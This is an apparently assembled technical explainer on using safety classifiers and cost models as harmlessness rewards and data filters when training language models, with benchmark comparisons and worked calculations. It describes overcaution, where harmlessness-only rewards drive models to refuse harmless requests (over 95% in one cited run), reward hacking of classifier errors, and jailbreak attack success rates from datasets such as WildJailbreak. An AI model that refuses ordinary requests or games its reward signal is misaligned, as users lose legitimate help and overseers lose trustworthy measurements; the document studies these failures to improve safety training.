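# Open safety classifiers and cost models as harmlessness rewards in language model training

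## Safety classifiers, cost models and how they enter training

Safety training teaches a language model to withhold harmful answers while still answering ordinary requests. This requires judging whether each of a very large number of answers is harmful. Human annotators are slow and expensive at that scale, so developers use another model for much of the work. A *safety classifier*, or guard model, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful. Meta (Llama Guard), the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard) and Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen3Guard) have all released downloadable classifiers. These are best known for blocking harmful inputs and outputs in finished chatbots, but developers also use their labels earlier, to train the chatbot itself.

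A *cost model* scores how harmful an answer is, with zero as the line between safe and harmful. It learns from human safety labels and human comparisons of which of two answers is less harmful. The comparisons let it also tell which of two harmful answers is worse. The best-known cost model comes from Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023.

Either kind of signal can fail in two ways. The model being trained, called the *policy*, may keep producing harmful output that the classifier misses. It may also start refusing harmless requests, usually those that resemble harmful ones, which is called *over-refusal*. A fall in measured harm therefore means little unless the reader also knows whether the policy refuses more harmless requests, and who or what measured the harm.

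### The training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the policy's parameters to make those answers more probable. The developer can use a safety classifier only to select the training examples, not to compute the update.

Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. The developer either trains a *reward model* to score answers in agreement with those marks, or skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, as direct preference optimisation does. In safety work, the reward model usually measures helpfulness and a separate signal measures harm.

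In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own answers, a scoring function gives each a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The danger is *reward hacking*, where the policy raises the measured reward through the scoring model's errors, without the improvement that the developer wanted. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy maximises the average of

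r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. KL measures how far the policy π's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. In the notation of Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, answer i receives the advantage

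Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, the reward is 1 for an answer that a safety classifier passes and 0 for one that it flags, and six pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each flagged one −1.73. All six passing answers get the same push upward, whether they are curt refusals or careful, useful replies. If all eight pass, nothing separates them and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. Zhu and colleagues, who used GRPO to train a guard model, dropped such examples beforehand: they sampled eight outputs for each and kept only those with a mixture of right and wrong verdicts. They also switched the drift penalty off, so it is not a fixture of every GRPO run.

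The *harmlessness term* is the part of a reward that depends on a safety classifier or cost model. How that classifier or cost model was developed limits how good the term can be.

### Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard

All three are ordinary language models fine-tuned to write a short verdict. They differ in their fine-tuning data, their list of harms and the questions the verdict covers.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took opening prompts from Anthropic's human preference data on harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write a mix of cooperating and refusing answers. Meta's in-house red team then labelled prompts and answers separately, producing 13,997 annotated pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and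 illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. Coverage is very uneven, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm.

Llama Guard takes the safety rules as part of its input. Each query contains the list of categories with their descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to safe, so that the classifier would apply only the rules listed in the query. A developer can therefore try different rules without retraining the classifier.

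Later versions of Llama Guard widened the list. Llama Guard 3, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, has fourteen categories. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card lists thirteen hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, plus abuse of code interpreters. One category, "specialized advice", covers financial, medical and legal advice, which many chatbots give every day. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts images alongside text. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a line of category codes, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page.

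Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, found existing open classifiers weak on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play) and nearly useless for telling whether a chatbot had refused. So they trained WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with an answer. Most of the data is synthetic. It includes synthetic prompts paired with both refusals and compliant answers, as well as harmless prompts that look harmful. The harms fall into thirteen subcategories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. GPT-4 checked the synthetic answers, and in an audit of 500 items its labels matched the human majority on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal, but only 82% for answer harm. WildGuard's output has three lines, which state whether the request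 is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger effort, with over 1.19 million training samples, support for 119 languages and dialects, and models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger Qwen models supplied most of the labels by voting, which reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-annotated validation set. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1, or 100 on a percentage scale. The categories include violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, copyright, politically sensitive falsehoods and a broad class of "unethical acts" that includes insults. A ninth category, jailbreaks, applies only to prompts.

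Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", marks content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Few annotated examples of it existed, so the Qwen Team created more. It split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, using different mixes of examples to make one strict and the other loose. Both then labelled the other half, and items on which they disagreed were labelled controversial. The report is inconsistent about which of the two received the extra safe examples, but changing the ratio of safe to harmful training examples changes how much content a classifier labels harmful. Users can treat controversial content as harmful (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For answers, Qwen3Guard also labels whether the chatbot refused.

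### From a label to a number

A bare label is a coarse training signal, but a finer one lies just beneath it. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Llama Guard's reply has to begin with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" at that first position serves as a harm score:

s(x, y) = P(first token is "unsafe" | rules, x, y)

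The network computes the probability of "unsafe" from a raw score z for each token. Counting only the tokens "safe" and "unsafe", this probability is s = 1 / (1 + exp(z(safe) − z(unsafe))), so if z(unsafe) is 2 higher than z(safe), s = 0.88. The developer then picks a threshold or uses s directly. With WildGuard, the developer uses the probability of "yes" right after the words "Harmful response:". With Qwen3Guard, the developer has to choose whether the probability of "controversial" counts towards harm.

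The score measures the classifier's confidence that an answer breaks a rule, not how harmful the answer would be. A mild insult that clearly falls in a category can therefore score higher than dangerous instructions in unfamiliar wording. Cost models are better suited to measuring severity, at least by design, because their training data include comparisons of how harmful answers are.

### Filter, penalty and constraint

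The simplest way to use a score is to filter training examples. The developer keeps an example only if s is below some threshold. The examples may come from an existing dataset or from the policy itself. In *rejection sampling*, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the developer continues fine-tuning it on the answers that pass.

In reinforcement learning, the score can enter the reward directly. A typical form is R = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y), where r measures helpfulness, s measures harm and λ is a fixed weight. Other designs give a reward of 1 for a response classified as safe and 0 for one classified as harmful, or subtract a fixed penalty when the classifier flags a response. The developer has to guess in advance how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm, and the best guess may change as the policy improves.

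A constraint replaces that guess with a limit. The policy maximises helpfulness while keeping its average cost at or below a chosen level. In practice, a *Lagrange multiplier* enforces the limit. This is a weight on the cost that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it. Safe RLHF uses this method with its cost model.

The classifier's mistakes have different effects in filtering and in reinforcement learning. A filter lets through the harmful answers it misses, at roughly the rate they already occur in the data. Under reinforcement learning that rate can grow, because a harmful answer that the classifier passes earns full reward and the policy then produces more like it. Replacing a fixed penalty with a constraint does not solve this problem, because the multiplier responds only to the cost that the cost model estimates.

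### How well the classifiers agree

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the main open classifiers on seven English sets of answers labeled for harm. One set, SafeRLHF, comes from the data used to train the cost model of the same name. Zhu and colleagues repeated that measurement in 2026.

| Classifier | Average F1, seven sets (Qwen Team) | F1 on SafeRLHF (Qwen Team) | F1 on SafeRLHF (Zhu and colleagues) |
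|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 70.7 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 67.5 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 79.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 83.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |

The averages come from a developer's test of its own product, and Qwen3Guard's figure uses the better of strict and loose mode on each set. Using strict mode throughout makes little difference, giving an average of 83.6.

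The low SafeRLHF scores are harder to dismiss. Rao and colleagues compiled the sample of 2,000 answers that later comparisons appear to reuse, and they report that half of the answers are harmful. Labelling every answer harmful would give an F1 of 66.7 on such a set, and three of the four classifiers score lower than that. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 45.2 would mean that it detected 29% of the harmful answers if it raised no false alarms, or 32% if it also flagged a tenth of the safe ones. Used as a penalty in training, at the same threshold and on similar answers, it would miss about two thirds of what these annotators call harmful.

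Yet Meta reports an F1 of 93.9 for the same classifier on its own English test of answers, with a false positive rate of 4.0%. Both results can be right, because Meta's test follows Meta's list of hazards, and its model card warns that each classifier should do best on data labelled under matching rules. Results for another classifier, BeaverDam, also suggest that familiarity with a test's definition of harm matters more here than general ability. Its developers, some of whom also created Safe RLHF, trained it on their related BeaverTails data. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, it scored 72.1 on SafeRLHF, higher than even Qwen3Guard's later result, but only 58.4 on answers from the HarmBench test, where WildGuard reached 86.3.

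Qwen3Guard's two modes allow a more direct check, since they use the same classifier and differ only in the threshold for calling content unsafe. On SafeRLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. The differences are larger for prompts, and the better mode depends on the dataset. Strict mode scores higher on Aegis, an Nvidia dataset with strict labels (91.4 to 76.0), but lower on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set (68.8 to 81.3).

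Some of the disagreement arises because people also disagree about what is harmful. Three annotators independently labelled WildGuard's test items, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. Kappa was 0.72 for whether an answer was a refusal and 0.50 for whether it was harmful, so a classifier can hardly agree with every annotator about harm.

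Newer comparisons don't change the ranking. Zhu and colleagues report F1 scores across five text sets, weighted by size, of 61.9 for Llama Guard 3, 60.0 for Llama Guard 4, 74.7 for WildGuard and 78.8 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. Their own 7-billion-parameter guard model scores 75.0, and their results are somewhat more credible because they rank a competitor above it. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, also find Qwen3Guard slightly ahead of their own model on answers, with an average of 0.86 against 0.83 over three sets. Llama Guard 4 scores much lower on two of the three (0.64 and 0.67) but comes close on the answers to XSTest (0.88 against Qwen3Guard's 0.92). Singh, Doshi and colleagues also note that the field still has no shared standard for harm categories and each dataset defines its own.

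When the measured harm rate falls during training, it is always harm as one classifier defines it. A second classifier that was not used to train the language model gives better evidence, but it is still not fully independent, because the classifiers share data. Llama Guard and WildGuard both draw on prompts that Anthropic collected, and the GuardReasoner-Omni training set includes WildGuard's data.

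### Why a harmlessness term alone favours refusal

Even if the classifier were perfect, a reward for harmless answers would still reward refusals, even when the request is harmless, because a refusal contains no harm. The table applies labels like WildGuard's to two invented requests, with a reward of 1 for any answer that is not harmful.

| Prompt | Answer | Refusal? | Harmful answer? | Reward for harmlessness |
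|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" | Refusal: declines to help | Yes | No | 1 |
| | Safe alternative: explains how to call a locksmith to one's own door | No | No | 1 |
| | Full compliance: explains how to force the lock | No | Yes | 0 |
| Harmless: "How do I kill a Python process?" | Refusal: declines to discuss violence | Yes | No | 1 |
| | Safe alternative: suggests restarting the computer | No | No | 1 |
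| | Full compliance: gives the command | No | No | 1 |

For the harmful request, the reward separates compliance from the other two. For the harmless one, it gives every response the same score, so the refusal passes as safe even though it is a failure. Rao and colleagues use the Python question to argue for a separate refusal label. Their training data contain real cases of this kind, such as a refusal to answer "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?" that is labelled "not harmful".

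With an imperfect classifier, a refusal can earn more than a safe full answer. Suppose the classifier has a 4% false positive rate, as Llama Guard 3 did in Meta's test, and never flags a refusal. A full answer to a harmless prompt then earns 0.96 on average, while a refusal earns 1. The gap is likely to be wider on harmful prompts, because a safe alternative has to discuss the dangerous topic and is more likely to be flagged. A refusal therefore earns at least as much as any other answer to every prompt, so a policy can maximise this reward by always refusing. When the Qwen Team rewarded a small model solely for Qwen3Guard's safe verdict, the model's refusal rate rose above 95%.

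The reward needs another component to discourage refusal. This can be a helpfulness score, since refusals are rarely helpful, or an explicit penalty for refusing. An explicit penalty requires a classifier that recognises refusals, and a harm label is a poor substitute. Rao and colleagues tested treating every "safe" verdict from Llama Guard 2 as a refusal. On answers to XSTest, this gave an F1 of 64.1, compared with 71.0 for a search for stock refusal phrases and 92.8 for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard performs about as well as WildGuard at this task.

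### The tests

To learn how training changed a policy, researchers need to test it on both harmful and harmless prompts and count refusals separately for each. The *refusal rate*, the share of all test prompts that the policy declines, is not very informative when it combines the two.

HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), supplies harmful requests and automated methods for attacking a model with them. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that draw an answer a stated judge classifies as harmful. HarmBench includes its own classifiers for this, but many researchers use another judge, and given the disagreements above, attack success rates from different judges are not directly comparable. In tests of classifiers, such as the comparison with BeaverDam, "HarmBench" refers to a fixed set of 602 prompts with answers and human labels, and the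 score measures the judge rather than the policy.

A jailbroken model may agree to help but give a vague or useless answer, which a crude yes-or-no judge still counts as a successful attack. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) addresses this by giving refusals zero and grading other answers on how specific and convincing they are, so vague or useless answers score low.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), tests for the opposite failure, over-refusal. Its safe prompts contain words or themes that might trigger a refusal, including homonyms (such as "kill" in the Python question), figures of speech, historical events and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. It also includes harmful counterparts to check that a policy doesn't simply comply with every request. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, also measures over-refusal, using a far larger collection of machine-written prompts.

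Jiang and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They extracted jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, then combined them to disguise harmful requests and to rewrite harmless ones in the same style. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and either 210 harmless ones, according to the Qwen Team, or 250, according to Rao and colleagues.

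One of the WildGuard experiments shows why a classifier should be judged on both the attacks it stops and the harmless prompts it blocks. Rao and colleagues placed different classifiers in front of Tulu 2, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, and used GPT-4 to judge the results on WildJailbreak. Without a classifier, the attack success rate was 79.8%, and the model refused none of the harmless prompts. The stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard cut the attack success rate to 12.4% but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 16.0%. With WildGuard, the two rates were 2.4% and 0.4%. A version of Tulu 2 trained on WildJailbreak's safety data, with no filter, had rates of 2.3% and 1.2%.

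A single refusal rate over the whole set would hide most of that. The set has at least eight harmful prompts for every harmless one, so a policy that refused all the harmful prompts and answered all the harmless ones would have a refusal rate of about 90%.

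## Filtering fine-tuning data and sampled answers with a safety classifier

To filter training data, a developer runs the safety classifier before training begins and trains the policy only on the examples that pass. The developer can delete harmful examples from an existing dataset, sample several answers to each prompt and keep the safe ones, or keep a prompt only if all its sampled answers are safe. The choice of method affects which prompts remain in the training data as well as which answers.

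### Deleting harmful examples from a dataset

To filter a dataset, the developer scores every prompt and answer and deletes those whose harm score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 5% of a dataset's 100,000 answers are harmful, and the classifier catches 85% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones.

| | Before | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,000 | 4,250 | 750 |
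| Safe answers | 95,000 | 2,850 | 92,150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,100 | 92,900 |
| Harmful share | 5% | 60% | 0.8% |

In general, if a share h of the answers is harmful, and the classifier catches a share t of these and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the harmful share after filtering is

h′ = h(1 − t) / [h(1 − t) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

The result depends mostly on t. On the SafeRLHF answers, Llama Guard 3's F1 score was consistent with catching 32% of the harmful answers and flagging 10% of the safe ones. At those rates, the filter would delete 11,100 of 100,000 answers and leave 3,400 harmful ones among the remaining 88,900, reducing the harmful share only from 5% to 3.8%.

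The safe answers that the filter deletes are also unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 5,000 of the 95,000 safe answers discuss a dangerous subject responsibly, and the classifier flags 30% of those but only 1.5% of the rest. It still flags 2,850 safe answers in total, but filtering removes 30% of the examples of how to answer a sensitive question well.

### Sampling several answers to each prompt

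When the developer has prompts but no suitable answers, the policy or another model can write them. Let a be the probability that one of the model's answers to a given prompt passes the classifier. If the developer samples n answers and keeps any that pass, the prompt survives with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If all n have to pass, it survives with probability aⁿ. With five answers per prompt, the two rules treat difficult prompts very differently:

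| Chance that one answer passes | Prompt survives if any of five passes | Prompt survives if all five pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 100% | 59% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |

If a model samples five answers to each of 500 easy prompts with a 99% pass rate and 500 hard ones with a 50% pass rate, keeping prompts with at least one safe answer leaves all the easy prompts and about 484 of the hard ones. Requiring all five answers to be safe leaves about 475 easy prompts and 16 hard ones, so the hard prompts shrink from half of the data to 3%. The model most needs training on these hard prompts. They also suit GRPO, which requires answers to the same prompt that earn different rewards.

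The strict rule protects better against the classifier's misses. Suppose a model always answers a certain prompt harmfully, and the classifier misses 15% of such answers, independently each time. A single sampled answer then has a 15% chance of entering the training data. With five samples, the chance that at least one gets through is 56%, so sampling more answers makes a harmful training example more likely unless all of them must pass. The chance that all five pass is less than 1 in 10,000. Real misses are not independent, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the protection is weaker in practice.

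### SafeChain: five safe answers or none

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, applied the strict rule to build training data for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. They drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, in equal numbers from its four types. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-70B, wrote five answers to each prompt. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard labelled all five answers safe, then picked one at random as the training answer.

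| Prompt type | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direct | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88% |
| Harmless, written like a jailbreak | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88% |
| Harmful, direct | 12,500 | 8,591 | 69% |
| Harmful, written as a jailbreak | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74% |
| Total | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

The share of harmful prompts fell from 50% to 45%. Trimming beyond the filter may account for part of this drop, since the total is a round number and the two harmless types have identical counts.

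Jiang, Xu and colleagues chose Llama Guard after a test on 360 answers from six reasoning models. They labelled the answers by hand and dropped 88 as too ambiguous. On the remaining 272, Llama Guard agreed with the human label 88.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for HarmBench's classifier. The test therefore didn't measure accuracy on the most ambiguous quarter of the answers.

They fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek reasoning models on the result, and Llama Guard also judged the outcome. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers fell from 63.6% to 46.6% on StrongREJECT's prompts and from 50.4% to 38.8% on WildJailbreak's. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, barely changed (39.3% to 39.6%). The 8-billion-parameter model improved by similar amounts.

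A comparison dataset paired the same 40,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no chain of reasoning. Training on it reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's harm rates much further, to 4.8% and 3.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score dropped sharply, to 14.5%. Since the prompts were identical, the difference came from the answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. In later tests reported in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), models trained on SafeChain refused at most 2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so over-refusal does not explain SafeChain's smaller gains.

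### When safe-looking examples weaken safety

Lee and colleagues also trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on SafeChain. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful, before and after training.

| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 63.6 → 54.6 | 53.2 → 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 54.0 → 46.3 | 49.7 → 42.5 |
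| Qwen3, 4B | 8.3 → 41.2 | 43.0 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 4.5 → 39.0 | 38.4 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 3.2 → 46.7 | 35.1 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 5.1 → 46.7 | 36.5 → 36.5 |

The DeepSeek models improved, as in the original experiment. The four Qwen3 models rarely gave harmful answers to StrongREJECT's direct requests before training, but did so about 40% of the time or more after training on data that Llama Guard had classified as safe.

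R1-70B, which wrote the training answers, may explain this. Jiang, Xu and colleagues found that 44.7% of its own answers to StrongREJECT were harmful, as were 32.8% of its answers to WildJailbreak. The Qwen3 models ended up close to these rates. They may have learned R1-70B's general way of responding from its safe answers, then applied it to the kind of prompt that the filter had removed. Alternatively, fine-tuning itself may have eroded their earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that this can happen even when the user does not intend it. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

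In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its own answers instead of using an outside teacher. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and they again kept only prompts for which all five were safe. Training on these answers did not help, and the average of the three harm rates and the XSTest refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. The model already handled the selected prompts safely, so it had little to learn from them.

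The reasoning that precedes a refusal also matters. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from refusals in their own training data but kept the final answers, the same average worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, however, it improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. Two datasets with equally harmless final refusals can therefore have different effects on the models trained on them.

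Removing poor examples can also make a model less safe. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used keywords to remove refusals from Tulu2Mix, the general fine-tuning data behind the chat model Tulu 2. Some of these answers began with a refusal and then complied anyway, so they looked like bad training examples. Removing the refusals raised the trained model's attack success rate on HarmBench from 20.8% to 59.1%, because the refusals, though flawed, had been teaching the model some caution.

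Adding public safety datasets did not repair the damage, and the attack success rate was 66.0%. Two of these datasets consist of human comparisons between answers, and the model trained on the preferred ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that this was the problem, because a preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative and may still be poor. A safety classifier could remove the harmful preferred answers but, like the keyword search, it cannot predict what a model will learn from the remaining examples.

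### ThinkSafe: refusals in the model's own words

Lee and colleagues address the missing hard prompts by making safe answers more common before filtering. Their method, ThinkSafe, adds an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model generates one answer, including its reasoning, and the researchers keep it only if Llama Guard 3 classifies it as safe. The model answers harmless prompts without the instruction, and those answers go through the same filter. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the answers they kept, with the instruction removed from the prompts, so that it learns to refuse harmful prompts without being told to.

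Nearly all answers passed the filter. For Qwen3-8B, it removed 0.16% of the answers to harmful prompts and 0.74% of those to harmless ones. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, it removed 4.8% and 1.1%. Only the smallest DeepSeek model lost a sizeable part of its data, at 12.9% and 11.0%. The prompts came from SafeChain, so they had already been filtered once, and many of the hardest were probably missing.

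The results below are percentages before and after training. Llama Guard 3 judged harm, WildGuard judged refusals, and the last column is the average score on four mathematics and science tests.

| Model | HarmBench, harmful | StrongREJECT, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, safe prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 68.4 → 40.4 | 66.5 → 33.9 | 52.8 → 38.0 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
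| Qwen3, 8B | 35.1 → 9.1 | 4.5 → 0.3 | 38.4 → 7.4 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 67.3 → 53.0 | 82.1 → 74.1 | 51.6 → 40.5 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 52.3 → 27.1 | 54.0 → 26.5 | 49.7 → 21.2 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |

Harm fell in every case, with little increase in over-refusal or loss of reasoning ability. Qwen3-8B refused three of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from one. But the small DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers to three quarters of StrongREJECT's requests. The method depends on the model recognising harm when prompted to refuse, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may fail on models with no earlier safety training.

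Llama Guard 3 both filtered the data and judged the harm, which would normally cast doubt on the gains. A variant that filtered with WildGuard instead provides a check. The trained Qwen3-8B had almost the same harm rates as with Llama Guard 3 filtering (9.6%, 0.3% and 7.1%), although it refused 3.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of classifier. However, filtering removed so few answers that the choice could hardly have mattered much, and the instruction to refuse probably accounts for most of the improvement.

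They also give a mathematical argument for training a model on its own answers. Let π₀ be the starting model and a the probability that its answer to a given prompt passes the filter. The answers that pass follow a distribution π₀⁺, which is π₀ with the failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities divided by a. For any other distribution q that contains only passing answers,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = −log a + KL(q ‖ π₀⁺)

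The left side measures how far the training answers are from what the model would have written. The term −log a is the smallest this distance can be when failing answers are excluded. The last term is zero if the training answers are the model's own passing answers, and positive if they come from another model and follow a different distribution. By the same reasoning, if each answer has a quality score between 0 and 1, such as whether it is correct, filtering changes the average score by at most 1 − a.

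For Qwen3-8B on harmless prompts, the limit is about 0.7 percentage points. It applies to the training answers, regardless of how well the model learns from them. For harmful prompts, the instruction also changes which safe answers the model writes, so the argument for the smallest possible change no longer strictly holds. Still, the general idea fits the results of a data exchange between two models of similar size, in which Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 percentage points when it trained on filtered answers from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model.

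### How refusals take over the data

When several answers pass the filter, keeping the one with the lowest harm score favours refusals, which the classifier rarely flags. Suppose a model refuses a harmless but sensitive question 10% of the time, and refusals always score lowest. If the developer samples five answers to each such question and keeps the one with the lowest score, 41% of the training answers to these questions will be refusals. With sixteen samples, 81% will be.

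A plain threshold raises the share of refusals much less. If the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the full answers to these questions and no refusals, refusals rise from 10% to about 14% of the answers that pass. SafeChain picks at random among five passing answers, which also avoids favouring refusals within a prompt.

Developers sometimes want only refusals for prompts they consider harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) adapted ThinkSafe's method to political persuasion, so that Qwen3-8B would refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Answers to harmful prompts passed the WildGuard filter only if they were refusals. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted answer. Retrying with more samples and stronger instructions reduced that number to 79.

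Llama Guard 3 had rejected only 0.16% of the same model's answers in ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe used different prompts, and its test was also different because Llama Guard 3 can label an answer safe even if it is not a refusal. Llama Guard 3's election category covers false information about electoral systems and processes, so it largely excludes political persuasion.

After four epochs of fine-tuning on refusals obtained by retrying, Qwen3-8B refused 84.8% of the harmful political prompts, up from 9.5%. Its average harm rate on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. The fall in harm rate is strong evidence by the usual standard, because it was measured with Llama Guard 3, which was not used for filtering. However, even an independent harm judge cannot detect excessive refusal, because refusals are harmless.

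### Keeping harmless requests answerable

The best-tested remedy is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which WildJailbreak includes by design. It has 50,050 direct harmful prompts, 50,050 direct harmless ones, 82,728 jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, refusing the harmful prompts and complying with the harmless ones.

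Jiang, Rao and colleagues used a safety classifier at an earlier stage, to find prompts that elicit harmful answers. They collected real chat prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, gave them to Tulu 2 and kept those whose answers Llama Guard judged harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts from which to extract jailbreak tactics. A developer can therefore use the same classifier to collect hard prompts that a safety filter would discard.

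Jiang, Rao and colleagues tested what each type of prompt contributes by removing the refusals from Tulu2Mix, adding different parts of WildJailbreak, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. HarmBench's classifier judged the attacks, and GPT-4 judged the refusals. All figures are percentages.

| WildJailbreak data added | HarmBench attacks succeeding | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | XSTest safe prompts refused | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
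|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful types only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |
| Direct prompts only, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

Adding harmless examples to the fine-tuning data reduced the model's refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks from 136 of 250 to four. Protection weakened only slightly, with attacks from WildJailbreak succeeding 1.7% of the time instead of 0.2%. The model also kept its general ability. Compared with the version trained without any WildJailbreak data, it scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (6.29 against 5.84 out of 10), and slightly lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions (74.6% against 75.9%).

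XSTest would have missed most of this over-refusal. Its prompts are short and direct, and the refusal rate on them differed by only 1.2 percentage points between the models trained with and without harmless examples. The model had learned to refuse a style of prompt that XSTest does not contain. A filter that removes more of one prompt type than another could cause the same problem, so developers need to check the mix of prompt types after filtering.

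In a more targeted version, López-Ávila and colleagues generated a harmless version of each harmful political prompt, on the same subject, and added about 5,000 of these to the refusals from single attempts. On harmless versions of a separate set of prompts, over-refusal fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful versions fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The drawback was clearer here, since the model answered about one more harmful request in every 25.

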